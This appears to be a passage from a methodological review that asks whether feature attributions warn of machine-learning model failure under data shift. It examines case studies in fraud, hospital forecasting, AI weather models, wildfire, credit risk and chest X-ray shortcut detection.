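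### The theorem and its assumptions

Lee also explains the pattern mathematically. The conformal method scores an answer by adding up the model's probabilities from the most likely answer down to that one. If the three possible answers have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, their scores are 0.60, 0.85 and 1. Coverage falls if more of the true answers score above the threshold.

The theorem splits the prediction into a part *g* that uses only the top feature and a part *h* that uses the rest:

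$$\hat p(y\mid x)=C\,g(y\mid x_1)+(1-C)\,h(y\mid x_{\text{rest}})$$

It assumes that after the shift *g* gives the true answer a probability of at most ε, while *h* works as well as before, giving the true answer an average probability of *h̄*. With *K* possible answers, the average score of the true answer then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[s]\ge C\bigl(1-(K-1)\varepsilon\bigr)+(1-C)\bigl(1-(K-1)\bar h\bigr)$$

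The proof uses the fact that every answer ranked below the true one is less probable. If the true answer's probability is tiny, the answers below it can have very little probability in total, so its score must be close to 1. With three answers, ε = 0 and *h̄* = 0.4, the lower bound is 0.36 for a concentration of 20% and 0.84 for 80%. The bound rises with *C* whenever ε is smaller than *h̄*.

The theorem's assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. If the top feature fails completely and the others don't change, a model that gives more weight to the top feature will obviously degrade more. Lee points out that the *C* in the theorem is a weight on probabilities, whereas the measured concentration is a share of SHAP values on the log-odds scale. A higher lower bound also does not prove that the score itself is higher.

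For tasks with many possible answers, the bound is often too weak to rule out any score. Lee checked it against the data by assuming that the remaining features do no better than guessing. For the shipping condition, with 45 answers and a concentration of 50.7%, this assumption gives a bound of 0.518, and the observed average was 0.98. But if the remaining features gave the true answer even a 5% chance on average, the bound would drop below zero, and any score would satisfy it.

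### Where concentration misleads

At a cut-off of 40%, the measure wrongly flags the sales office task, which lost no coverage. Lee attributes this to the model also relying on the sales organisation, a feature for which 61% of values occur in both the old and the new data. The proposed exception for models with a stable second feature is based only on this task.

The shipping point is harder to classify. Its average loss was 18.5 points, but its median loss over the 50 training runs was 1.2, because most runs stayed reliable and a few failed badly. Lee calls it a false positive in one place and counts it as a correct warning in another. Outside the supply-chain data, two datasets lost more than 15 points of coverage, and the measure flagged one of them.

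The correlation varied by model type. It was 0.67 and 0.55 for two other kinds of boosted trees, 0.43 for a neural network and 0.30 for a random forest. Lee argues that boosting builds up reliance on one feature, while a random forest spreads reliance out by averaging over many independent trees. For the sales group, the neural network had a concentration of only 27.5% and still lost 78 points of coverage, so low concentration does not show that a neural network is safe. However, eight tasks are too few to establish that the model types differ, because a gap between 0.83 and 0.30 could arise by chance.

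A model's concentration also doesn't indicate how much coverage another model trained on the same data will lose. For the shipping condition, one of the other boosted-tree models had a concentration of 53.7% and lost 1 point of coverage, while LightGBM had a concentration of 50.7% and lost 72 points.

It is also unclear how bad the failures were. Lee concludes that the models became confidently wrong, but accuracy for the shipping condition rose by 11.9 points while coverage collapsed. Coverage can also fall when a model is confident and correct. The score includes the answer's own probability, so a correct answer with a probability of 98% has a score of 0.98. If the threshold was set when the model was less confident, the set can leave out this answer and even be empty. The usual form of the method reduces this problem with a random adjustment, which Lee left out. Rising accuracy and shrinking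 sets fit this explanation at least as well as Lee's.

For both the shipping condition and the sales group, the main feature was the sales document's identification number, and only 2% of its values appeared in both periods. Anyone who knows what the number is could reject a model that depends on it, without needing a cut-off or a theorem. As in the earlier example of temperature and the calendar, the attribution helps because a person can compare it with what they know about the subject.

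### Card fraud with steady rankings

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, reports a case in which performance fell sharply but the order of the attributions hardly changed. Ozechi trained a model on the first 60% of a time-ordered set of online card transactions and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 transactions each.

The model is an Isolation Forest, which does not use fraud labels. It splits the data at random and treats a transaction as suspicious if only a few splits separate it from the others. The attributions come from ExIFFI, a method made for such models, which scores each feature by the splits that isolate the transaction.

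Between the first and last windows, the fixed model's PR-AUC fell by 46%. PR-AUC averages precision (the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent) over all levels of recall (the share of frauds caught). Over the same period, the feature rankings of neighbouring windows had correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, and the five largest features' share of the attribution fell from 18% to 17%.

Precision depends on how common fraud is, so part of the decline might come from a lower fraud rate. Suppose the model remained equally good at separating fraudulent from honest transactions. The odds that a flagged transaction is fraudulent would then change in proportion to the odds of fraud overall, which limits how far precision can fall at any level of recall:

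| Window | Fraud rate | Largest fall in precision due to the fraud rate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32% | – | 0.0349 |
| 2 | 3.49% | 20% | 0.0337 |
| 3 | 3.13% | 28% | 0.0327 |
| 4 | 3.75% | 14% | 0.0317 |

In the last window, the lower fraud rate can explain at most a 14% fall in PR-AUC, well short of the actual 46%. PR-AUC continued to fall between the third and fourth windows, although fraud became more common again. The fraud rate probably contributed to the steep drop between the second and third windows, but it can't account for the overall decline.

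Ozechi also trained four more models, one on each window, and tested each model on all four windows. All four did worse on the last window than on the first, even the one trained on the last window, so the original model was not simply out of date. Later frauds seem to have stood out less from ordinary transactions. ExIFFI explains why the model scores a transaction as unusual, so its average attributions can stay much the same when fraudsters learn to blend in.

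Ozechi attributes the decline to covariate shift, because two tests found no significant change in the relation between features and fraud. In one test, a classifier trained on fraud labels did not get significantly worse. But Ozechi scored that classifier by ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the fraud rate, and the Isolation Forest by PR-AUC, so the two results are not directly comparable. Finding no significant change also does not show that the relation stayed the same.

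The rank correlations are hard to interpret without a null distribution. All but about ten of the 376 features received some credit, but most received very little, so chance could reorder many of them. We don't know whether two random samples from the same window would agree at 0.82 or at 0.99. The correlations also stayed in a narrow range while performance fell unevenly, which suggests that they did not track performance.

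Ozechi also measured fidelity, which can change while the ranking stays the same. The test replaces a transaction's five top-ranked features with their typical values from the training period and measures the relative change in the model's score. The average change fell from 3.49% to 3.17%, a decline of 9.1%. Replacing five random features changed the score by only about 0.2%, so the explanations still identified features that mattered.

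The decline does not necessarily mean the explanations became less accurate. The top five features also had a slightly smaller share of the attribution in the last window. If the model's scores came to depend on more features, replacing any five would have less effect, even with perfect explanations.

Fidelity in this sense can be computed without fraud labels, and for the fixed model both fidelity and PR-AUC fell in every window. But any two quantities that fall steadily over four windows will appear perfectly related. For the model trained on the second window, fidelity dropped from 0.0335 to 0.0290 and then recovered to 0.0308, while performance kept declining.

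Ozechi found that when a retrained model replaced the fixed one, the features identified in the old explanations had only 72% to 77% as much effect on the new model's scores as those identified in new explanations. This ratio didn't fall over time. A bank that has to justify its decisions should therefore generate new explanations whenever it updates the model.

### Rankings that never change and rankings that always do

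How rankings behave depends heavily on the data, as other records show. In *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit risk, the SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 have a correlation of 0.996, although the distribution of one input, the share of available credit that borrowers were using, changed substantially. *CredWise* does not treat that change as proof that the model got worse, and if the model didn't get worse, the stable ranking was the right result.

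In *LAMDA* (2025), by contrast, the feature rankings for Android malware change greatly from month to month. The sets of the 100 most important features in consecutive months have a Jaccard distance of about 0.9, so they share only about 18 features. An alarm for a large change in the top features would go off every month. The same measurements were more stable on a second malware dataset, so a cut-off chosen on either dataset would be useless on the other.

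A large monthly change in attributions can come from new software, retraining or noise in the SHAP estimates. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) separates some of these causes over 21 months. It explains one model trained on the first three months, then repeats the analysis with a model retrained every month, so only the second analysis includes the effects of retraining. It also compares attributions separately for all transactions, actual frauds and the 1% of transactions with the highest scores. The highest-scoring group is especially useful for rare events because an analyst can select it without labels and ordinary transactions don't dominate it.

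### Six years of triage and eleven of patient arrivals

Longer records allow a comparison between the pandemic and quieter years. Williams and colleagues ran their Western Australian admission model, whose bed forecast got worse while its accuracy improved, through the 24 quarters from 2018 to 2023. They computed SHAP values only for a retrained model and pooled them over the six years, so the study can't show whether attributions would have given a warning.

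This example does show that a simple input monitor can raise alarms even when a model's performance has barely changed. The population stability index compares the share of cases in each category with the share in the training data, and values above 0.25 conventionally count as a large shift. The index for the presenting complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters, so an alarm set at that level would have sounded almost continuously, including in 2018, when the original model still did about as well as the retrained ones. Most of the decline in the original model's performance came between 2020 and 2022.

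The error of the bed forecast was a better monitor. Computing it requires only the actual number of admissions, which the hospital has by the next day. A hospital that tracked this error would have had a warning, and could have partly fixed the problem by retraining the model every three or six months, which reduced the average error from 7.4 beds a day to between 4 and 4.5.

In *Forecasting patient flows with pandemic induced concept drift using explainable machine learning*, Susnjak and Maddigan (2023) used records from 2011 to 2022 to forecast daily arrivals a week ahead at two urgent care clinics in Auckland. They retrained their models every week, but the average percentage error of their best model rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.6% in 2020 at one clinic, and from 10.1% to 16.5% at the other.

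SHAP showed that New Zealand's COVID-19 alert level was one of the most important features by the end of 2021, although it had played no part in 2019. The model could not have used the alert level earlier because it had never varied. The model could learn how a lockdown affects arrivals only after one had occurred, so the change in attributions, which shows how the model adapted, could appear only after the forecasts had already failed.

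The same feature may later have made the model less accurate. In 2020, adding the alert level and other features, such as internet searches for symptoms, reduced the error for the first clinic from 13.7% to 11.6%. In the first half of 2022, after the government had replaced the alert levels with a traffic-light system, the model with the added features had a slightly higher error than the one without them (9.7% against 9.2%).

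Some studies of "importance drift" have the same limit on timing, though this isn't obvious. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* measures the importance of each variable by cross-validation within each month, which requires waiting for that month's outcomes and fitting models to them.

### Hindsight, small samples and the choice of events

In a replay, the researcher can choose what to plot after seeing what happened. Duckworth and colleagues showed the three features whose importance rose most after the pandemic began and the three whose importance fell most. Even in an ordinary spring, some features will change more than others. In February 2020, the hospital would have had to monitor every feature, with thresholds set on earlier data. Lee similarly compared five measures of concentration and found that only the top feature's share correlated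 significantly with the loss of coverage. After correction for the five comparisons, that correlation's p-value on the eight tasks is 0.05, at the edge of significance. The 40% cut-off also comes from those eight tasks.

Large datasets do not make up for a small number of shocks. Southampton's 82,402 visits include only one pandemic, and so do the supply-chain records, however many tasks and training runs Lee derives from them. None of these studies covers close to five independent shocks, and even a monitor that gave a warning before five out of five could have a true success rate as low as 55%, because a monitor with that rate has a 5% chance of catching all five.

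COVID-19 is the shock in the Southampton, Auckland and supply-chain studies, and in the 2020 spending data that Zafar and colleagues used. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) also examines the pandemic, using models that predict death after surgery and were trained on 102,666 cases from 2014 to 2019. The pandemic changed so much at once that almost any statistic would have moved, so it is a poor test of whether attributions are better than simpler measures. It also provides little evidence about small or slow shifts, which a hospital is more likely to overlook.

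The start date of the pandemic shock depends on the place. Western Australia had its first major wave in early 2022, which was the worst quarter for the model of Williams and colleagues. A researcher who dated the shock there to March 2020 would have counted a correct alarm in January 2022 as nearly two years late.

A fairer replay would set the attribution metric and the alarm threshold using only the first years of data, then run the monitor through every later period, including calm ones. The Western Australian records would suit this well because they contain 24 quarters with known outcomes. A researcher could count the false alarms before 2020 and compare the date of the first correct alarm with the date when the bed forecast began to fail.

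## Studies of extreme weather, floods and financial stress

Historical records contain few independent shocks, and an event that has never happened has no known outcome to test a model against. Weather researchers can partly get around both problems by removing the strongest storms from the training data, training a new model, and then having it forecast those storms.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), by a team led by University of Chicago researchers, describes tests of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts weather worldwide, after strong storms were removed from its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. A version trained without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three of five categories of wind strength, could not forecast Category 5 storms. Versions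 trained without the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin, the Atlantic or the Pacific, had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in the basin left out. The network could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

The test measures only forecasts, but its models would also be good for testing an attribution monitor. One version forecasts a Category 5 storm in the Atlantic with some skill, and another fails on the same storm. A useful monitor would raise an alarm only for the version that fails.

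### A record storm in Dubai

Several of the same researchers then studied a real gray swan, the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model, rainfall averaged 60 mm in 12 hours over a 100 by 100 km square around the city. Two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, could have encountered at most 33 mm there in training.

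GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead. FuXi predicted the right time and place, but its peak stayed below 33 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute GraphCast's success to "translocation", meaning that it learned from storms of the same kind elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, which brought equally heavy or heavier rain in its training data. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. Its five-day forecasts were poor for the heaviest storms worldwide, those with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. In 2026 the university publicised this work in the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. The longer version of that title adds an important condition, "by Learning from Other Regions".

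The inputs were unusual mainly in combination. Southerly winds as strong and humidity as high as those before the storm had each occurred around Dubai, but never together. A monitor that checked one input at a time might have missed the change, while one that checked the pair would have raised an alarm. That alarm would have been correct for FuXi but false for GraphCast, although both received the same inputs.

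More recent models are better at predicting where a storm will go than how strong it will be. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI models with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, predicted the storm's position more accurately than the centre's forecast for about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025. But FGN and GenCast, another AI model, tended to underestimate peak winds. For record-breaking weather, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) found that physics-based models were still more accurate than AI models.

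Training is one cause of the weak storms in AI forecasts. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) explain in *WP-MIP* that researchers trained many early AI models to minimise squared error. A sharp storm forecast in slightly the wrong place is then penalised twice, once where the storm was forecast and once where it occurred, so a blurred forecast scores better.

Chalumeau and colleagues also suspect the training data, because ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds. If they are right, attributions would not reveal the problem, because a model trained on storms with understated winds would process a new storm the same way it processed those.

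### Maps of what a forecast depends on

Gradient-based attributions map the places that affect a weather model's particular forecast. Sun and colleagues computed such a map for GraphCast's forecast of rain over Dubai six hours ahead. Nearby weather mattered most, but the map also showed some influence from as far away as the Pacific.

No weather system can travel from the Pacific to Dubai in six hours. The Pacific's influence on the forecast may reflect something useful, such as the season, or it may be a flaw that doesn't show up in the forecast score. Sun and colleagues interpret this influence as support for translocation because it shows that GraphCast uses information from far away.

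However, the map shows which current weather affects the forecast, not which past storms the model learned from. A network that applies the same calculation at every location can learn about Dubai's rain from a storm in Florida even if each forecast uses only local weather. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a clear test would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which would take too much computation. They also did not make a map for FuXi, so we can't tell whether the distant influence contributed to GraphCast's better forecast.

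*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents software that draws such maps for Aurora, another AI weather model. Its example is a humidity forecast for Zurich on a warm, humid day in July 2024. Integrated gradients gave positive attributions to temperatures southeast of the city and negative ones to an area near Lyon. RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records how the forecast changes, highlighted similar regions. For forecasts further ahead, the important regions moved to western France and northern Spain, from where the wind was blowing towards Zurich.

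The pattern is physically plausible, and the attributions passed a basic check by losing their structure when the researchers randomised the model's weights. But Koprolin and colleagues warn that visual agreement is not enough to establish a physical mechanism. The example also gives no evidence of early warning, because it covers an ordinary summer day and does not compare the maps with forecast errors. A model could use air from the right direction and still predict the wrong humidity.

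Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradients to create extreme storms instead of explaining them. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and made small changes to the initial weather. A model then forecast a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The forecast storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, and lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. They found similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

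These storms could be useful for emergency planning, but they have no observed outcome. People also construct inputs that fool a model by searching for small changes with a large effect, so an altered storm might depend on an error in the weather model. One check would be to start a physics-based model from the same altered weather and see whether it produces a similar storm.

### How forecasters checked explanations of rain in Korea

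For *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025), Kim, Choi and colleagues worked with South Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences on a neural network that predicts rain one to six hours ahead from radar images. To choose an attribution method, they deleted the parts of the input that each candidate method rated highest and measured how quickly the predictions got worse. They chose integrated gradients because the predictions got worse fastest with it. This test has the weakness described earlier, because a radar image with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data.

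Outside experts then examined cases of extreme rain from 2020. In one, moist air from two seas met over the Taebaek Mountains, and the attributions highlighted that area, as the experts would expect. In another, a band of monsoon rain was moving in from the west, and the highest attributions were along the edge of the radar's range. Kim and colleagues consider this an artefact, because the rain was probably coming from beyond that edge.

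The attributions at the edge may still describe the model correctly, since the first signs of incoming rain appear there. But a forecaster would be wrong to conclude from them that the storm was forming at the edge. The attributions also suggest a weakness in the model, which could be tested by comparing its errors for rain that starts inside the radar's range with its errors for rain that comes from outside.

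Kim and colleagues also averaged attributions over 75 cases to see how far from a location the model draws information for its forecast. The distance was about 150 km. Rain moving at 60 km an hour covers that in two and a half hours, so they suggest that the model's forecasts for three or more hours ahead may be guesses.

Ordinary scores had already shown that these forecasts were poor. For heavy rain, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events caught, fell from 0.60 for forecasts one hour ahead to 0.33 at three hours and 0.13 at six. The attributions helped identify a likely cause and a possible remedy, giving the model data from a wider area. As with the hospital's missing COVID-19 category, they helped diagnose the problem but gave no early warning of it.

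### Why flood forecasts have a built-in lead

For a river, we would like to know whether a model's attributions or its errors change first as the flow rises from ordinary to record levels. The answer depends partly on timing, because we can compute the attributions as soon as the model makes a forecast but can't measure the error until the forecast period is over.

Suppose a model predicts a river's flow in six hours, in cubic metres per second, as 0.9 times the current flow plus 2 times the recent rain in millimetres. On an average day the flow is 100 and the rain is 5 mm, so the model predicts 100. (The numbers are invented.)

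| | Current flow | Recent rain | Predicted flow | Attribution to flow | Attribution to rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day after a wet spell | 150 | 8 mm | 151 | 45 | 6 |
| Start of a flood | 150 | 60 mm | 255 | 45 | 110 |

When the heavy rain falls, rain replaces current flow as the most important feature. The attributions are the same whether or not the forecast is correct. If the soil absorbs water as usual, the flow reaches 255, as the model predicted. If the ground is already saturated and twice as much of the rain runs off, the flow reaches 375 and the forecast is 120 too low.

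An alarm based on attributions would therefore come six hours before anyone could measure the error, but it would also come when there was no error. A rain gauge would give the same warning at the same time. To show that attributions add useful information, a study of real floods would have to compare them with rainfall and river levels, and include storms with similar rain in which the forecast was accurate. It would also have to measure how early the alarm comes relative to the model's first bad forecast, not relative to the later river measurement that reveals the error.

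### Explaining only the fires a model predicted

Wildfire studies often use SHAP to check whether a model's predictions make physical sense. In *From Black Box to Insight* (2025), Vu, Wu and colleagues trained five kinds of model on data from the Mediterranean and from California. Temperature had the most influence on the predictions in both regions, and humidity also mattered in the Mediterranean. These results are consistent with what scientists know about fires.

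But Vu and colleagues computed the explanations only for fires that the model had predicted correctly. The results show that these predictions were plausible. They cannot show whether attributions look different when a model misses a fire or raises a false alarm, so they are not evidence that attributions can be used to warn of failure.

Vu and colleagues conclude that early signals in the attributions could help predict fires further ahead, which is different from warning of model failures. In the Mediterranean data, the model uses the 30 days before the day it predicts, and some features had high attributions as early as the fourth of those days. However, the model also had data from the last few days, which had more influence overall, so the early attributions do not show that it could predict the fire without the later data. Training a model only on the early days would test this.

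Another of their experiments shows that features with low attributions can still be informative. A model trained on all 24 features had an accuracy of 87.2%. Accuracy was 83.9% with only the ten features with the highest attributions, and 80.1% with only the ten with the lowest. The low-ranked features probably contain much of the same information as the high-ranked ones.

### When good models disagree about extremes

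Climate scientists use *extreme event attribution*, a separate field from feature attribution, to estimate how much climate change contributed to a particular disaster. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested whether machine learning can estimate this contribution for California wildfires. Their models predict the chance that a fire will grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day. They compared each model's prediction for the actual weather with its prediction for the same day in a simulated climate without human-caused warming. If the chance is 6% with warming and 4% without it, for example, climate change has multiplied the risk by 1.5.

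The six models had similar AUCs, from 0.86 to 0.89. But on 253 of the 380 days with extreme fire growth, their estimates conflicted on whether climate change had increased or reduced the risk. On a typical day, the highest estimate of the risk ratio was 4.66 times the lowest.

This disagreement carries over to feature attributions. Suppose an analyst computes SHAP values for one of these days, using the same day in the cooler climate as the baseline. The values must add up to the difference between the two predictions, so their total would be positive for some models and negative for others, even though the models score about equally well. A SHAP plot from one model can therefore describe that model accurately and still be a poor guide to what made the fire more likely.

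Averages over many fires were much more reliable than estimates for single fires. Every model estimated that climate change had increased the overall risk, and the highest estimate was only 1.18 times the lowest. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend estimates for groups of events rather than single events. An analyst who computes attributions for a few extreme cases should be similarly cautious.

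The AUC was also a poor guide to which model to trust. In simulations where Chou and colleagues knew the true effect of climate change, the AUC had a median correlation of only 0.19 with the error in the estimated effect. Calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual frequencies, had a correlation of 0.76. But when they simulated a large shift, to the much hotter climate at the end of this century, the correlation for calibration error dropped to 0.36, no higher than the AUC's in that climate.

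Agreement between models did not show that they were right either. For the end-of-century climate, they disagreed about the direction of the effect on only 70 of the 380 days, but in the simulations the calibration error was about five times as large as for the climate without warming. A large temperature change can push all the models' predictions in the same direction even if no model predicts the size of the effect correctly.

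### Whether a larger shift does more damage

In the wildfire simulations, the larger change in climate did more damage. Monitoring systems are often built on the assumption that this holds in general, and give the most urgent alarm to the largest shift. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested this assumption on two general-purpose forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without retraining them or using attributions.

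They studied nine shifts in road traffic data, three in each of three datasets. For each shift, they measured the distance between the old and new readings and the change in forecast error. The results for San Diego were:

| Shift | Distance (vehicles per 15 minutes) | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| Known to new locations | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
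| Peak to off-peak hours | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

The smallest shift was the only one that made the forecasts worse. Across the nine shifts and both models, the correlation between the size of the shift and the increase in forecast error was −0.51. This does not show that larger shifts are safer, because nine shifts are too few and light traffic is easier to predict. When Bishi and colleagues judged the models against a simple historical average for the same conditions, the correlation was 0.02.

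The result also depends on how one measures harm. Off-peak errors in San Diego were smaller when counted in vehicles, but there were also far fewer vehicles. As a proportion of traffic, Chronos-2's error rose by 63%.

Bishi and colleagues trace part of the mismatch to the models' design. Both models subtract the recent average from the data and divide by its spread before making a forecast, then reverse these steps. For any positive number *a* and any number *b*, the forecast *f* therefore satisfies

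$$f(ax+b)=a\,f(x)+b$$

Suppose a model predicts 520 vehicles and the true number is 500. If a new shopping centre adds 300 vehicles to every reading, the model predicts 820 and the true number is 800. The data have moved by 300, but the error is still 20.

An attribution monitor would also raise an alarm about this harmless shift, because the total of the SHAP values would rise by the same 300.

The weekend failure had a simpler explanation, similar to that of the withheld cyclones. Bishi and colleagues trained a separate traffic model on a sample of weekday data, and its average error on weekends was 29.3 vehicles. When they used a sample of the same size that included weekends, the error was 15.4. The error depended on whether the model had trained on similar conditions, and a calendar was enough to identify the days at risk.

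### Credit models in nervous markets

Financial studies make more direct claims about early warning. Baviskar's index combines two measures of attribution change with a language model's rating. Baviskar tested it on US consumer loans from 2014 and 2015, grouped by the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in the stock market. Loans from days with a VIX below 15 counted as "calm" and those from days above 20 as "stress". Baviskar trained a separate model on each group to predict which borrowers would default, then used an algorithm to make small input changes designed to mislead the model.

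| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, before and after the attack | 1.000 → 0.955 | 1.000 → 0.912 |
| Accuracy, before and after | 99.85% → 59.40% | 99.70% → 61.55% |
| Expected loss per loan, before and after | $157 → $491 | $162 → $482 |
| Semantic robustness index after the attack | 0.90 | 0.68 |

An index of 1 would mean that the attack had not changed the explanations. Baviskar points out that in the stress group, the AUC fell by nearly twice as much and the index was much lower. Because the index fell by a larger percentage than the AUC, Baviskar infers that explanations change before performance does.

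The experiment can't show this because it uses only one strength of attack and has no timeline. The comparison also depends on measuring performance by AUC. In the calm group, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points while the index stayed at 0.90, well above the 0.75 at which Baviskar would begin closer monitoring, so it would not have flagged a model that was wrong about four loans in ten. Accuracy also fell by a larger percentage than the index in the stress group.

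A lender could have detected the attack in both groups with a much simpler monitor, the average prediction, which requires no labels or explanations. Expected loss is the predicted chance of default multiplied by the amount at risk, so a threefold increase means the predicted chances roughly tripled.

The original AUC of 1.000 is another reason for caution. Nobody can predict loan defaults almost perfectly from what is known when the loan is made, so the inputs probably include information recorded later, such as payments received. Baviskar attributes the score to the sampled data being easy to separate. High market volatility in 2014 and 2015 is also not the same as a financial crisis, and the attack was artificial. The two groups had different models, so the difference between them may come from the models rather than market stress. Baviskar describes the index as exploratory and suggests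 using it only to select cases for human review.

### Stable explanations at the bottom of the market

Rao and Rojas (2025), by contrast, treat stable attributions as reassurance in *Predicting Market Troughs*. Their model estimates each day whether the US stock market is at or within five trading days of a major low. They trained it on data up to June 2023 and tested it on the following two years. They compared the average size of each feature's SHAP values in the first and second halves of the test period. The features ranked very similarly in both, which they present as strong evidence that the relation between the features and market lows had not changed.

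The comparison can't support that conclusion because, as explained earlier, a fixed model's attributions don't reveal concept shift. Rao and Rojas also prepared the data in a way that makes stable attributions more likely. They replaced each reading with its rank among the previous 252 trading days, about one year. A level of volatility that was extreme in one year and ordinary in the next would then receive very different scores. Because the scores tend to cover the same range each year, the model's inputs stay similar even if the market changes, which helps keep the average attributions similar.

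The averages are also weak evidence about market lows. The test period contained only two lows, one in each half, in October 2023 and April 2025. Each half has about 250 trading days, and only about six of them are near a low, so nearly all of each average comes from ordinary days.

The results are less reassuring when the predictions are compared with the true outcomes. Rao and Rojas tracked the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, over periods of 63 trading days. It stayed close to zero in quiet markets and rose sharply around both lows. They do not regard this as a failure, since these are the hardest days to predict. The model also ranked days well overall, with an AUC of 0.89. But a simple rule that signals a low whenever the VIX exceeds 40 had a slightly better Brier score (0.0140 compared with 0.0170), although its AUC was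 only 0.67. To find out whether the relation had changed, they would need to compare predictions with outcomes around many more market lows.

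## Studies of image classifiers and language models

Attributions can also be useful before a model is used on new data, if they show that the model relies on the wrong thing. The engineer who rejected the calendar model before the heatwave used them this way. Image classifiers are convenient for testing this idea because an analyst can overlay a map of the attributions on the picture. For language models, researchers more often examine the network's internal parts. In both cases, inspection is most valuable if it exposes a weakness that tests on new data have not yet revealed.

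### Chest X-rays in the pandemic

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. Their first dataset combined 408 images of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single US hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to identify the COVID-19 images. The second dataset came from a single region of Spain, so DeGrave et al. expected it to contain fewer such differences.

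In the 2020 preprint, networks trained on one dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from their training sources and 0.76 on images from the other dataset. For networks trained on the other dataset, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. These drops removed 47% and 60% of the networks' advantage over random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

DeGrave and colleagues then computed attribution maps with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows from the published figures, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart.

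To check the maps, they swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. For the patient without the disease, the predicted probability rose from about one in a million to 50%. For the patient with the disease, it fell from almost 100% to 99%, which is still a large change in the odds. Both changes were larger than nearly all of those produced by swapping random patches of the same size 1,000 times.

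Here, the test on outside images revealed the failure first. The maps then helped to explain it, and the edits confirmed the explanation. But the maps could have come first, since they require only images that the developers already had.

Explanations can also reveal a problem that a test on outside data misses. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned differently in both datasets. Part of the model's remaining score on outside images may therefore also have come from a shortcut, and that part could disappear at a hospital that positions its patients differently.

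Another way to find shortcuts is to test the dataset instead of the disease model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks designed to detect one property, such as image sharpness. If such a network can tell the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains a shortcut. The public COVIDx dataset had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither. Attribution maps are poorly suited to finding these shortcuts because they highlight regions, and sharpness is a property of the whole image.

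### Planted cues that the inspector does not expect

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if no cue had this effect on more than 10%.

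They compared maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for SmoothGrad and the hospital tag were:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: flawed model's map and an ideal map of the tag | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Tagged images: normal model's map and the same ideal map | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
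| Untagged images: flawed model's map and normal model's map | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much for a model that did not use it (second row) as for one that did (first row). Integrated gradients separated the two models better on the hand X-rays (0.67 against 0.46), but hardly at all on the dogs (0.79 against 0.77). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to edit the image and see whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did, but not proof of a shortcut. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

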